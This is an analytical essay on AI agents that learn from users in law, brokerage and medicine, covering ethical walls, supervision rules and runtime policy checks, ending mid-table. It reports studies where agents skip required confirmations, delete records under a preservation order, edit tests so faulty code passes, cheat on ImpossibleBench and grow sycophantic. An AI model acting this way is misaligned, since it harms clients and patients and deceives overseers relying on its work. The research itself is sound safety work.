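Pereyra (2026), in *Long Horizon Agents and Ethical Walls*, argues that agents make walls harder to maintain. Pereyra is a co-founder of Harvey, which sells a product that enforces walls. An agent may choose which of a firm's documents to read, and if it reads one from behind a wall, that is a breach even if the lawyer never sees the result. A lawyer who notices a conflict can decline the work, but an agent tends to use any context it has. Pereyra thinks context carried from one matter to another across a wall "unambiguously" contaminates the new work. That is too sweeping for a habit such as spelling dates in full, but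 it seems right for Alder's 24 months.

Many document systems fail open: they allow access when permission is unclear and record it for later review. Pereyra wants agents to fail closed, skipping any document they can't place within the current matter and telling the lawyer. This may make the work less complete. The same rule applied to memory would discard a useful note if nobody knew which client it came from.

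### Where legal products keep what they learn

In March, Pereyra proposed making the client matter a hard boundary for every agent, document and conversation. The memory feature Harvey released in August instead tied memories to the individual lawyer and applied them across all of that lawyer's work. The company was still building memory tied to a matter or project, and planned to add memory for whole organisations after that.

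A personal memory is less dangerous than a shared one because it reveals nothing the lawyer hasn't already been told. The remaining risk is that the agent puts one client's information into another client's document and the lawyer doesn't notice. Harvey's *Your Preferences, Committed to Memory* says the feature stores the lawyer's approach and preferences, "not client or project details". That helps, but preferences are hard to separate from client details. The company's own example, a general counsel who reads emails on his phone, is both a drafting preference and a fact about a client.

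The sample memories on the same page differ greatly in authority. "Use 'will' not 'shall'" is a style preference. "Build in 2nd-partner read" may be a firm's review rule. "Segregate JDA-privileged material" concerns documents shared under a joint defence agreement, where a mistake could expose another party's secrets. Harvey lets the lawyer edit or delete any memory in personal settings. If a firm relied on such a memory to enforce its second review, the lawyer whose work needed reviewing could delete the requirement as easily as a style preference.

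Harvey handles access to documents separately. In July it began enforcing walls that firms already maintain in Intapp's software, and Harvey (2026) announced that it would block any resource for which it couldn't confirm access. But according to Harvey's help page on ethical walls, the walls work through a client matter attached to each item, so a conversation with no matter attached has no wall. Attaching a matter is optional unless an administrator requires it for sharing, and even that setting doesn't cover certain items, including shared workspaces and playbooks (saved instructions).

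Anthropic's *matter-workspace*, another skill in the legal collection, keeps a folder for each matter. By default, an agent working on one matter never reads another matter's folder. Even if the firm allows this, the agent does it only when the user explicitly asks. Each folder also has a place for exceptions that apply only to that matter, which is where Alder's figure belonged. One of Anthropic's examples is a client that needs a 24-month liability cap instead of the house standard of 12. Because the skill consists of instructions to a model, a firm that needs to keep matters reliably separate should also restrict access to the folders.

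General-purpose assistants offer a rougher separation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate memory for each project. A lawyer could set up one project per matter, but chats outside projects share a memory. Deleting a chat does not delete memories taken from it, and the system doesn't log a user's edits to individual memories. Owners of a business account can export memories but can't view or edit an individual user's memories in the product. If a firm had to convince a judge that its wall had worked, it would struggle to show what the agent remembered on a given day.

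Vaquill AI, a smaller legal product, extracts memories automatically and has no button for saving them. These memories can include the names of cases the lawyer is researching, and the software adds relevant memories to later requests without telling the lawyer. Harvey's confirmation cards and citations at least give the lawyer a chance to object.

Misra and Kapoor, in *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, propose labeling each memory with its matter and access limits when the software writes it, then checking those limits every time the software reads it. They work on Thomson Reuters' legal assistant and are still developing the design. They claim that it would make a leak between matters impossible, because the model would never see a memory it wasn't allowed to use. This would certainly be safer than showing the model confidential memories and instructing it not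 to reveal them. But the label comes from the matter's records, so a misfiled document would produce a memory with the wrong label.

Their larger aim is hard to reconcile with the wall. They want the software to learn which methods work across many matters, for example that a way of drafting a clause survives to signing nine times in ten. Lawyers legitimately learn such things throughout their careers. A pattern drawn from enough clients may reveal nothing about any of them, but one drawn from three negotiations with a single company is close to a client file. Misra and Kapoor would require a knowledge manager to approve a method before it became a reusable skill. That person would need to know how many clients the method came from and who they were.

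They also cite *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a court held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were not privileged. The defendant had used the tool without a lawyer's direction and had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The court left open whether exchanges with a confidential tool used at a lawyer's direction might be privileged. The case gives firms a reason to care where client information goes, but it did not involve a memory that carried information between matters, so it only indirectly supports keeping matters separate within one.

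### Supervising an assistant that keeps changing

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers and the people who assist them act consistently with professional duties. State bars have mostly applied the existing duties to AI instead of creating new ones. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* does so explicitly and holds lawyers fully responsible for work they produce with AI.

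They disagree about whom the lawyer is supervising. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon applies rule 5.3 to the company that provides the agent, and doesn't treat the agent as an assistant. That suits faults in the product, but it fits less well when an agent has learned a bad habit from a partner at the firm, since the provider may not know about the habit and may have promised not to look.

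The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fills some of that gap by treating supervision of the technology as part of a lawyer's own competence. The more autonomy an agent has, the more oversight it needs. Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically, because updates and new models change it. The firm's own use can change it too, which the guidance doesn't mention, and those changes also call for reassessment, probably more often.

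California requires some steps whatever a lawyer's working style. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an agent file documents or communicate with the court by itself. Junior lawyers must judge for themselves whether a senior lawyer's instructions for using AI are proper. An associate who opens matters with the partner's agent therefore can't skip the conflict check just because the agent has a saved instruction to skip it.

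Clients can also add requirements. In California, a lawyer must follow a client's instructions limiting the use of AI. If Birch forbids the firm to use AI on its work, the agent must treat that instruction as binding, even though another client could allow it. The firm may also have to find what the agent has already learned from Birch's files, which is possible only if each memory is labeled with the matter it came from.

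### What a broker has to learn about a customer

In finance, some rules require brokers to learn about their customers. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, a broker who recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must understand the investment and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. That depends on the customer's investment profile, which includes age, finances, other investments, tax status, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, objectives and tolerance for risk.

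Tolerance for risk is one item on that list, but a customer who states a high tolerance does not waive the rule. Suppose a customer has $80,000, needs $60,000 of it for a house in 18 months, and tells the broker's agent, "I like big risks." A fund that could lose 40% might leave the customer with $48,000, which is $12,000 too little. The customer may be sincere, but the broker still has to weigh the statement against the need for $60,000 in 18 months. Under section 29(a) of the Exchange Act, even a signed waiver would not change that.

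Large institutions have more freedom than retail customers. FINRA's suitability rule, Rule 2111, covers recommendations outside Regulation Best Interest. A broker can meet its duty to assess suitability for a particular institutional customer if it reasonably believes the institution can evaluate the risks independently, and the institution affirmatively indicates that it is using its own judgement. The statement "we'll judge the risk ourselves" can therefore have legal effect when it comes from a pension fund, but not when it comes from a retail customer. An agent that stores only the statement can't tell whether it has legal effect.

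An agent that forgets what a customer says can be as bad as one that learns too much. The profile also includes other information that the customer discloses in connection with a recommendation. If a customer discussing a fund mentions that they have just lost their job, the broker can't safely let the agent discard this at the end of the session. A ban on all learning from use would have to allow another way of adding such facts to the customer's record.

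A customer's behaviour is weaker evidence than what the customer tells the firm. An agent might conclude from a year of dismissed warnings that the customer has a high tolerance for risk, when the customer just finds the warnings tedious. It should ask the customer before changing the profile. The SEC's record-keeping rule, 17a-3, already has a procedure for individuals' accounts where the broker must make these judgements. The firm sends the customer the account record to check at least every 36 months, and if the investment objectives change, it generally sends the updated record within 30 days. The customer can then correct mistakes that would otherwise stay in the agent's notes.

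Learning can also bring an agent's service under Regulation Best Interest, which does not protect customers who place orders without any recommendation. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, regulators consider whether the customer could reasonably see it as a call to action and how closely it is tailored to that customer. The message "You usually buy this fund on Fridays. Buy again?" is tailored and close to a call to action. An agent that began by remembering how to fill in an order form could start sending such messages with no change to its code, and its recommendations would then need a customer profile that nobody had collected.

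### Recording authority with the setting

Alder's consent, Birch's ban on AI and the investor's tolerance for risk are authorised settings, like the maximum dose in a clinician's insulin plan. They don't fit in a list divided only into preferences and procedures. The agent needs to store each setting's value and who has authority over it.

A simpler alternative is to rank instructions by their source. ThoughtSpot, which makes analytics software, ranks a user's personal memory below rules set for the whole organisation, and no personal preference can override a compliance rule. Misra and Kapoor would similarly let the higher-ranked source win, so that an instruction from senior counsel outranks a passing remark. This works for house style but not for legal authority, because who ranks highest depends on what is being decided. The client outranks the most senior partner on whether to settle,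 the lawyer usually decides which technical arguments to make, and neither can authorise a false statement to the court.

A usable record would therefore state who made the decision, what role authorized them to make it, who else had to agree, which matter or account it covers, and when it ends. Most preferences don't need this much detail, and a firm can let an agent learn how a lawyer uses commas without such a record. The record becomes necessary when a setting can change a mandated step or affect someone other than the user.

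This complicates all four approaches. Even a locked agent needs the record, because it has to find out whether Alder consented, and it will be wrong if it relies on a box that the partner filled in. A maker that approves changes in advance can approve a field for waivers, but has to specify what evidence the field requires. A runtime check has to confirm both that an exception exists and who granted it. People who supervise a learning agent need the record most, because a conversation that relies on a valid waiver can look exactly like one that relies on a partner's habit.

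## Whether learning from users weakens rule-following

Locking an agent, or fencing off its procedures, is worthwhile only if learning a user's preferences also changes how the agent carries out required steps. If the law partner's agent could learn to write shorter emails for years without any effect on the conflict check, the firm would be giving up a lot to prevent a rare problem. Supporters of supervised learning can reasonably ask for evidence that such changes occur.

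The comparison that would provide it is simple. Give the same agent the same cases twice, once with what it has learned and once without, and count how often it breaks the rulebook:

effect of learning = breach rate with memory − breach rate without memory

A third run, with harmless memories of similar length, would show whether a difference comes from what the agent learned or only from having more text to read. The run without memory is essential because a tester could otherwise blame learning for mistakes the agent would have made before it learned anything.

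### How often agents break rules before they learn anything

Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in each task the agent must either refuse a forbidden request or carry out a permitted one correctly. The overall score is not a compliance rate, because an agent can fail through a mistake that breaks no rule, or pass without reading the rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in the original version, τ-bench, because leaving the database unchanged counted as a correct refusal. *LEANGUARD* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring compliance separately from task completion.

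SOPBench is stricter. Its first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), passed an agent only if it broke no constraint, left the database in the right state and made the required checks in the right order. The 663 tasks covered banking, healthcare and three other areas. GPT-4o passed 69% of them, and six other models passed between 31% and 49%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks. These models are now old, so the figures mainly show how much compliance varies between models.

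*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent baseline from tests of 12 open models in simulated organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, an absent user has asked for something that the agent can complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacks a second signature. The right response is to leave the task unfinished and report back. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. Telling them to keep going until the job was done raised that to 43.6%.

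Those averages combine two very different groups of models. Without the extra pressure, six models broke the documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. The scenarios also deliberately force an agent to choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule, which most ordinary work doesn't do.

Breaches fell from 32.2% to 4.7% when the user stated the same rule. This is worrying because mandated procedures usually sit in documents, while preferences come from users. Even before an agent has learned anything from its user, it gives more weight to the user's words than to the firm's manual.

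### What one careless permission does

Liang and colleagues came closest to running the full comparison. Their agents wrote notes after a user had waived confirmation for a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. In a new session, the researchers gave each agent a high-stakes task with its note, a transcript of the chore, or no memory. Half of these tasks came from everyday life, including welfare, finance, immigration and legal matters, and in each one checking the records would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting.

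This table gives the share of everyday-life runs in which the agent acted without asking:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The permission came from coding tasks but did about as much damage in other work. It also led the agent to skip checks it could have made alone, as well as questions to the user. In one simulated task, Opus 4.7 had to apply rules for deleting old files, and an optional check would have shown that the rules covered correspondence under a legal preservation order. Without memory, it ran the check in all ten attempts. With a note in memory from an earlier task, in which it had deleted a scheduled job, it skipped the check every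 time and deleted eleven years of letters.

Notes usually did more harm than transcripts, which is a problem for anyone who favours notes because people can read them. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But reading the notes would not have reliably identified the dangerous ones, because notes that the judge considered fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest.

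### Preferences that have nothing to do with the job

A user's preferences can affect an agent's professional work even if they aren't about confirmation or rules. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private life, then a professional task in a field such as healthcare, finance or law. For example, an agent that remembers its user skims novels might set a data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The researchers counted how many critical settings the models chose worse values for with the memories than without them.

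Between 5% and 12% of the critical settings got worse with neutral memories, depending on the model, compared with 38% to 83% with memories of impatience, thrift or a taste for risk. The neutral memories matched the others in length and format, so extra text can't explain most of the difference.

These are worst cases because the researchers had a model rewrite each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the settings they affected. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. The experiment shows that a patient's impatience could plausibly affect a clinical setting, but not how often it would.

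It is also unclear how often ordinary conversation produces such memories. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday conversations with OpenClaw, a personal agent, using four models. They scored changes to the agent's stored files for weaker confirmation, wider use of tools and unchecked autonomy. Routine conversations scored between 3.9 and 6.7, about the same as conversations containing one inserted malicious instruction (3.7 to 7.1). *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a preference for fast checkout that gradually becomes permission to buy without confirmation. But Xu and colleagues scored only what the agent stored, so their result does not show whether these changes affect what it later does.

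### Memory and flattery

A sycophantic agent may be less likely to insist on a step its user doesn't want. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy with real users. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their usual questions, asking about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly, and counted the replies that didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

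Without any context, that happened in 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Giving the models a short profile distilled from the student's conversations was associated with increases of 45 and 33 percentage points. The full conversations had much smaller effects, 12 and 2 points. This gap resembles the one between notes and transcripts, but the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the gap.

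*PersistBench* (2026) likewise found that five models flattered users much less with memory switched off, though they still failed about 30% of the time. In a study by Liang and colleagues, users asked for kindness after a bad experience, and the resulting notes made four of five Claude models miss more errors in the users' mathematics. Opus 4.7 missed 22% of incorrect solutions with the notes and 16% without them.

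The flattery results don't involve mandated procedures. A model that avoids criticising a student might still ask a patient the required question about low blood sugar every morning. They matter more for steps that require judgement, such as telling a partner that a possible conflict is serious, than for steps that an agent either performs or omits.

### When one decision becomes a habit

Agents also learn from their own past actions. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned better ratings, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. The seven models made unsafe choices in an average of 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them.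 The researchers wrote the histories by hand to encourage unsafe choices, so that figure is weak evidence of how often agents make them in ordinary use.

In the same study, one customer-service agent learned from simulated customers for 100 rounds and was tested every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. This was a single agent with ten test questions, but it illustrates how a breach can become a precedent. A firm that reviewed the agent once a quarter might not notice the change until it was a well-established habit.

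An earlier decision can lead a model to break a rule later even when that decision was correct. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small models a queue of ten requests, such as refunds or file deletions. The seventh was forbidden, for example because the refund exceeded the approval limit and no manager had approved it. In one version, the third request resembled the seventh but was allowed because someone with authority had lifted the restriction. In the other version, the third request was ordinary.

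A correct exception made the later breach more common in all 13 models, though for two of them the increase was small enough to be chance. Nemotron 3.5 was the most affected, going from breaking the rule in 5.5% of runs to 52.9%. Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.5% to 23.4%.

This happened within one session, so it isn't yet learning from use. It would be if the agent saved the session and loaded it the next day.

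Liang and colleagues found something similar across sessions. Their agents first repaired ten outdated software tests, correctly changing each one to match the program. They then worked on programs with broken safeguards, where the test was right and the program wrong. One program kept certain records for 0 days instead of the documented 3,650. In 82% of runs with notes from the earlier repairs, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. The error would then pass every later inspection that relied on the test.

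### What doctors' overrides would teach an agent

For years, hospital record systems have warned doctors about risky prescriptions and let them accept or override the warnings. An agent that learned from approval would treat each override as a sign that the doctor did not want the warning.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 warnings about drug interactions in primary care from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers examined 496 overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 kidney-related warnings, of which prescribers overrode 78.2%. The researchers checked 289 of these overrides against medical records and found 29.4% appropriate.

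If those samples were typical, 100 warnings of each kind would divide roughly like this:

| Response | Drug interactions | Kidney-related |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 22 |
| Overridden appropriately | 41 | 23 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 19 | 55 |

The division is only approximate, especially for drug interactions, because that sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

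An agent that learned the usual response would stop showing both interaction and kidney warnings, because prescribers overrode most of each. Assuming that the accepted warnings were useful, it would remove 59 useful interaction warnings for every 41 useless ones, and 77 useful kidney warnings for every 23 useless ones. It would also be more confident about removing the kidney warnings, which prescribers overrode more often but with less justification.

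More data from the same doctor would not help. The 40 prescribers who saw the most kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, so an agent would learn fastest from the people who dismissed warnings most. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, which then extends to the warnings that matter. Once overriding is habitual, an override contains hardly any information about the patient.

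Doctors are allowed to override these warnings and are often right to, so hospitals should remove the useless ones. But the researchers had to examine patients' circumstances to identify them. The brokerage customer who closes every disclosure within a second gives the agent even less information about which disclosures are useless.

### Where learning did little or no harm

Some results suggest that learning from users does not always weaken rule-following. Fable 5 hardly changed in the permission experiment. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase in flattery, whether it was given full conversations or profiles. In Jin and colleagues' customer-service test, learning how much detail users wanted had no clear effect on task success, though the test did not count breaches.

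Memory can also improve compliance, depending on what it contains. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) gave agents a curated store of company rules and practices, and reported policy-compliant results in 88% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 95% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without it, the agents often went ahead with requests that broke a rule. An ordinary document search helped less, because it missed a general finance requirement whose wording did not resemble the employee's request. However, this memory came from the organisation, not from what users approved.

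Better training may reduce the problem. Tian and colleagues trained eleven of their models on the decisions of a model that precedents barely affected. Breaches after a precedent almost disappeared on new cases of the same kinds, and not because the models refused everything. The improvement was less reliable on kinds of task left out of the training.

Stronger models do not solve the problem by themselves. Opus 4.8 resisted careless permissions far better than Sonnet 4.6, but it did much worse on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. After ten legitimate test repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 4 percentage points. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19% when runs that hit the length limit were counted as honest, but it rose from 22% to 34% among runs that finished, so its apparent immunity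 is doubtful.

### Three explanations

The best-supported explanation is that agents apply preferences too widely. When Liang and colleagues changed only the memory, the behaviour changed, and Dabas and colleagues showed that neutral memories had little effect. Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Memories of a user's private habits shifted this activity in the same direction as a direct order to behave that way, and when the researchers shifted it back, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 cases. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) adds that an agent can apply one person's preference to other people or to a shared decision, which is a particular danger in a law firm.

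The evidence for the effect of precedents is nearly as good, at least in small models. When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the agent skipping the permitted request instead of granting it, the agent became more likely to skip the forbidden one too, because it was copying its own earlier decision. Most of the models they asked classified the forbidden request as allowed before granting it, so they seem to have misclassified the request rather than disregarded the rule.

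There is much less support for the idea that a long history crowds the rules out. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes that old material gradually dilutes the relevant parts of an agent's context, which sounds plausible. But in 98.3% of the document-rule breaches that Lee and colleagues recorded in agents under pressure to finish, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of those breaches, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Short notes usually did more harm than full transcripts in Liang and colleagues' study, and one precedent in a queue of two was enough in Tian and colleagues' study.

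The length of the history may still matter somewhat. Jain and colleagues found that long, unrelated conversations increased flattery by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dabas and colleagues found that biased memories drew the model's attention away from the request and the tool's instructions. None of these experiments lasted for months, so crowding could matter more in an agent with years of history.

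The remedy depends on the cause. If crowding were the main cause, a firm could repeat the rules more often or buy a model with a larger context window. For precedents, stating the facts of the case seems to help more. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's current status beside it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. General warnings were less effective. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate of bad settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. When Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat past experience as reference only, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

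### How closely the tests resemble regulated work

Most of these experiments exaggerate the danger. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that lay outside the original permission and loaded the note every time, whereas a real agent would search many memories and might not retrieve that one. Five of their six models came from Anthropic, and newer models have appeared since. Tian and colleagues mostly used small models with extended reasoning switched off, although the effect also appeared in four models with it on.

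In other respects, the tests may put less pressure on rule-following than real use does. A scripted user waives confirmation once, while the diabetes patient is impatient every morning. Real agents also accumulate notes that may reinforce one another, and few of these experiments covered more than a handful of sessions.

A bigger gap is that most of the agents had no explicit rule to break. In their permission tests, Liang and colleagues told the agents only to be careful with risky actions and to check with the user "when warranted". If a user has waived confirmation, an agent might reasonably think a check is no longer warranted. It would have less excuse to skip the check if a rulebook required it regardless of the user's preference.

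Two of the experiments did include an explicit prohibition, and learning or precedent still weakened it. ImpossibleBench's instructions tell agents not to modify the tests, but one Sonnet 5 agent with a note from earlier repairs dismissed that instruction as boilerplate. Tian and colleagues added a rule to tau2-bench's telecoms tasks that forbids restoring a suspended line after its contract has ended. All four models they ran on these tasks broke the rule more often just after correctly restoring another line.

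A test closer to the law partner's agent would combine Lee and colleagues' office documents with memories from a real user. The agent would be given the firm's conflict procedure, a year of notes on the partner's skipped checks, and a new matter to open. The researchers would then repeat the test without the notes, and again with notes on something unrelated, such as commas.

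## How much of a rulebook can be checked by separate software

A runtime check stays just as strict when an agent learns that its user is impatient, which makes it attractive if learning weakens rule-following. But it works only for rules that someone can turn into a test on data the software can read. Estimates of the share of rules that qualify range from 38% to 74%, depending largely on what the researchers counted as a rule.

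### From a written rule to a test

To turn a written rule into a software check, someone has to identify the rule's condition and the act it requires, find data that would show whether each is present, write the test, and decide what happens when an action fails it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing these checks. In one example, an agent must ask the user before sending money to anyone outside the family. The rule consists of an event (a transfer), a condition (the recipient is not a verified family member) and a response (ask the user). The response could also be to stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

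A maximum dose converts well. Suppose the insulin agent's rulebook says that no dose may exceed the maximum in the patient's plan. The event is the agent's attempt to issue a dose. The software needs the proposed dose and the maximum, which it should read from the clinician's plan and never from the agent's own message. The test is

proposed dose ≤ maximum in the current plan

If the maximum is 40 units and the agent proposes 42, the software blocks the dose. It should also block the dose if the plan is missing or out of date. *LEANGUARD* describes a system that treats missing or malformed data as an error for every rule, and allows an action only if all the relevant rules run without an error.

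Developers also need to decide what the software should do when an action fails a check. The same researchers built a search for a nearby action that the rules would allow, such as spending 40 units of a budget when 70 would exceed it. It found an allowed alternative in 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value. Software should not adjust an insulin dose this way, for example by reducing 42 units to a maximum of 40, because a dose above the maximum may mean that a reading is wrong or the patient is ill. It should issue no dose and alert the clinician.

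A required confirmation is also easy to turn into a software check, once the firm has decided what counts as one. If the brokerage customer says "yes" to a list of three orders, the firm must decide whether that covers all three or only the first. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares two such definitions on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Without checks, the agent broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes to records if each change needed its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" could cover a batch.

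The stricter reading is easier to enforce exactly. *LEANGUARD*'s system ties each confirmation to one action and its details, and accepts each confirmation only once. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, includes a related test that compares what the customer confirmed with what the agent submitted. This test would catch an agent that got approval for 100 shares and ordered 1,000.

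To check a rule about the order of steps, software needs a record of what the agent has already done. The law firm's software has to find a conflict search in that record before it issues a matter number. *Sapien* (2026) writes these rules as permitted sequences of tool calls. *Soteria* (2026) verifies the agent's whole plan before the first step, so a firm could reject a plan that lacks a conflict search before the agent fills in any forms.

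### A rule that resists conversion

FINRA requires brokers' communications with the public to be fair and balanced. Software can read these messages, but it is hard to write a test for whether they are fair and balanced. Suppose an agent writes, "This fund returned 12% last year. Like any investment, it can lose value." A programmer could require a sentence about risk, ban the word "guaranteed" and compare the 12% with the fund's records. The message would pass all three tests, but if the fund lost 35% the year before, a compliance officer might well call the message misleading. A stricter test that required five years of returns would block a good answer to a customer who had asked only about last year.

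Software can check many rules only in part. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can check the deadline by counting the business days between two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would certify disclosures that nobody had assessed.

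A firm can sometimes make the judgement in advance. Its compliance department could approve a short and a long description of the fund, and the software would check that the agent had used one of them word for word. The agent could still learn which version a customer prefers. Questions nobody anticipated would have to go to a person.

### Counting the rules that qualify

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, analysed the rulebooks of three agent benchmarks, one of them medical. They judged that conventional software could enforce 74% of the requirements. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the details of an action before it goes through. Rhodes counted both individual conditions and whole rules, and found that software could check a lower share of the whole rules.

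| What the researchers counted | Share that fixed code can settle |
|---|---|
| Requirements in three agent rulebooks | 74% |
| Conditions in a working credit agent's rules | 67% (49 of 73) |
| Conditions in the EU AI Act and FINRA text | 66% (153 of 231) |
| Whole FINRA rules | 38% (20 of 53) |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a rule often contains several conditions and code can check the whole rule only if it can check every one. If code can check 66% of conditions and each rule has two independent ones, it can check about 44% of rules (0.66² ≈ 0.44), not far from the figure for whole FINRA rules. The lower figure better indicates how many rules a firm could hand over to software entirely, while the higher one suggests how much of a reviewer's work software could take over, for instance by enforcing the disclosure deadline while a person decides what is material.

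All of the figures are rough. One person sorted the FINRA rules, and a language model labelled the conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA. Hong and colleagues drafted the medical rulebook with GPT-5.2 rather than taking one from a hospital. None of the counts covers a law firm's procedures, many of which depend on judgements such as whether a client has understood a risk.

A checkable rule is also no use until somebody writes the check. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that Hong and colleagues had hand-coded checks for 23 of the 88 rules in the medical rulebook.

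### When a language model writes the checks

Writing checks by hand is slow, so several groups have used language models to write them. Yu and colleagues split the written rules into clauses. A model then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools the clause should restrict. The model does this five times, and only rules that appear in most of the runs are kept. An ordinary program checks each proposed rule for faults that would stop it from working.

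That program found structural faults in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One shop rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could start. In a separate trial without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

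A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong requirement. A telecoms rulebook required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request is legitimate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the new rule, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

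Formal logic can find more of the structural faults. A tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, looks for rules that allow everything, forbid everything or contain impossible conditions. *MANTRA* (2026) compares generated checks with a model of how the agent's tools work, using a solver, a program that searches for contradictions between logical formulas. A contradiction may mean that a check is too weak or too strict.

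None of this can establish that a check means the same as the sentence it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can test this directly, because the sentence may be ambiguous. *interwhen* (2026) therefore has a person confirm that the formal version matches the text before software proves that the code matches the formal version. In *LEANGUARD*, researchers also corrected the 45 rules by hand, and the paper acknowledges that its proofs would not reveal a mistake made at that stage.

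Vague instructions produce especially poor translations. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules for a household robot. They report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. Nearly everything the rules blocked was unsafe, but the rules missed 29% of the unsafe cases. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

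Strictness is a concern in the medical work too. Mondl and colleagues automatically translated the 88-rule medical rulebook and replayed recorded runs against the translated rules. The agent tried to change a record in 86 of the runs where the 23 hand-coded rules were already in force, and the translated rules would have stopped 85 of those runs. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation. The hand-coded checks may have missed a great deal, or the translated ones may be too strict for daily use. A replay can't show which, because the agent cannot ask for the missing confirmation and try again.

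### What the checks prevented, and what they cost

Live tests give a better idea of the drawbacks. The table includes Yu and colleagues' two sets of customer-service tasks, *LEANGUARD*'s tests of five models on the same benchmark, and Wang and colleagues' household robot with hand-written rules. For the robot, the last two columns cover only safe tasks.

| Test | Breaches without checks | Breaches with checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
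|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% of changes | 2.6% of changes | 39.2% | 47.6% |
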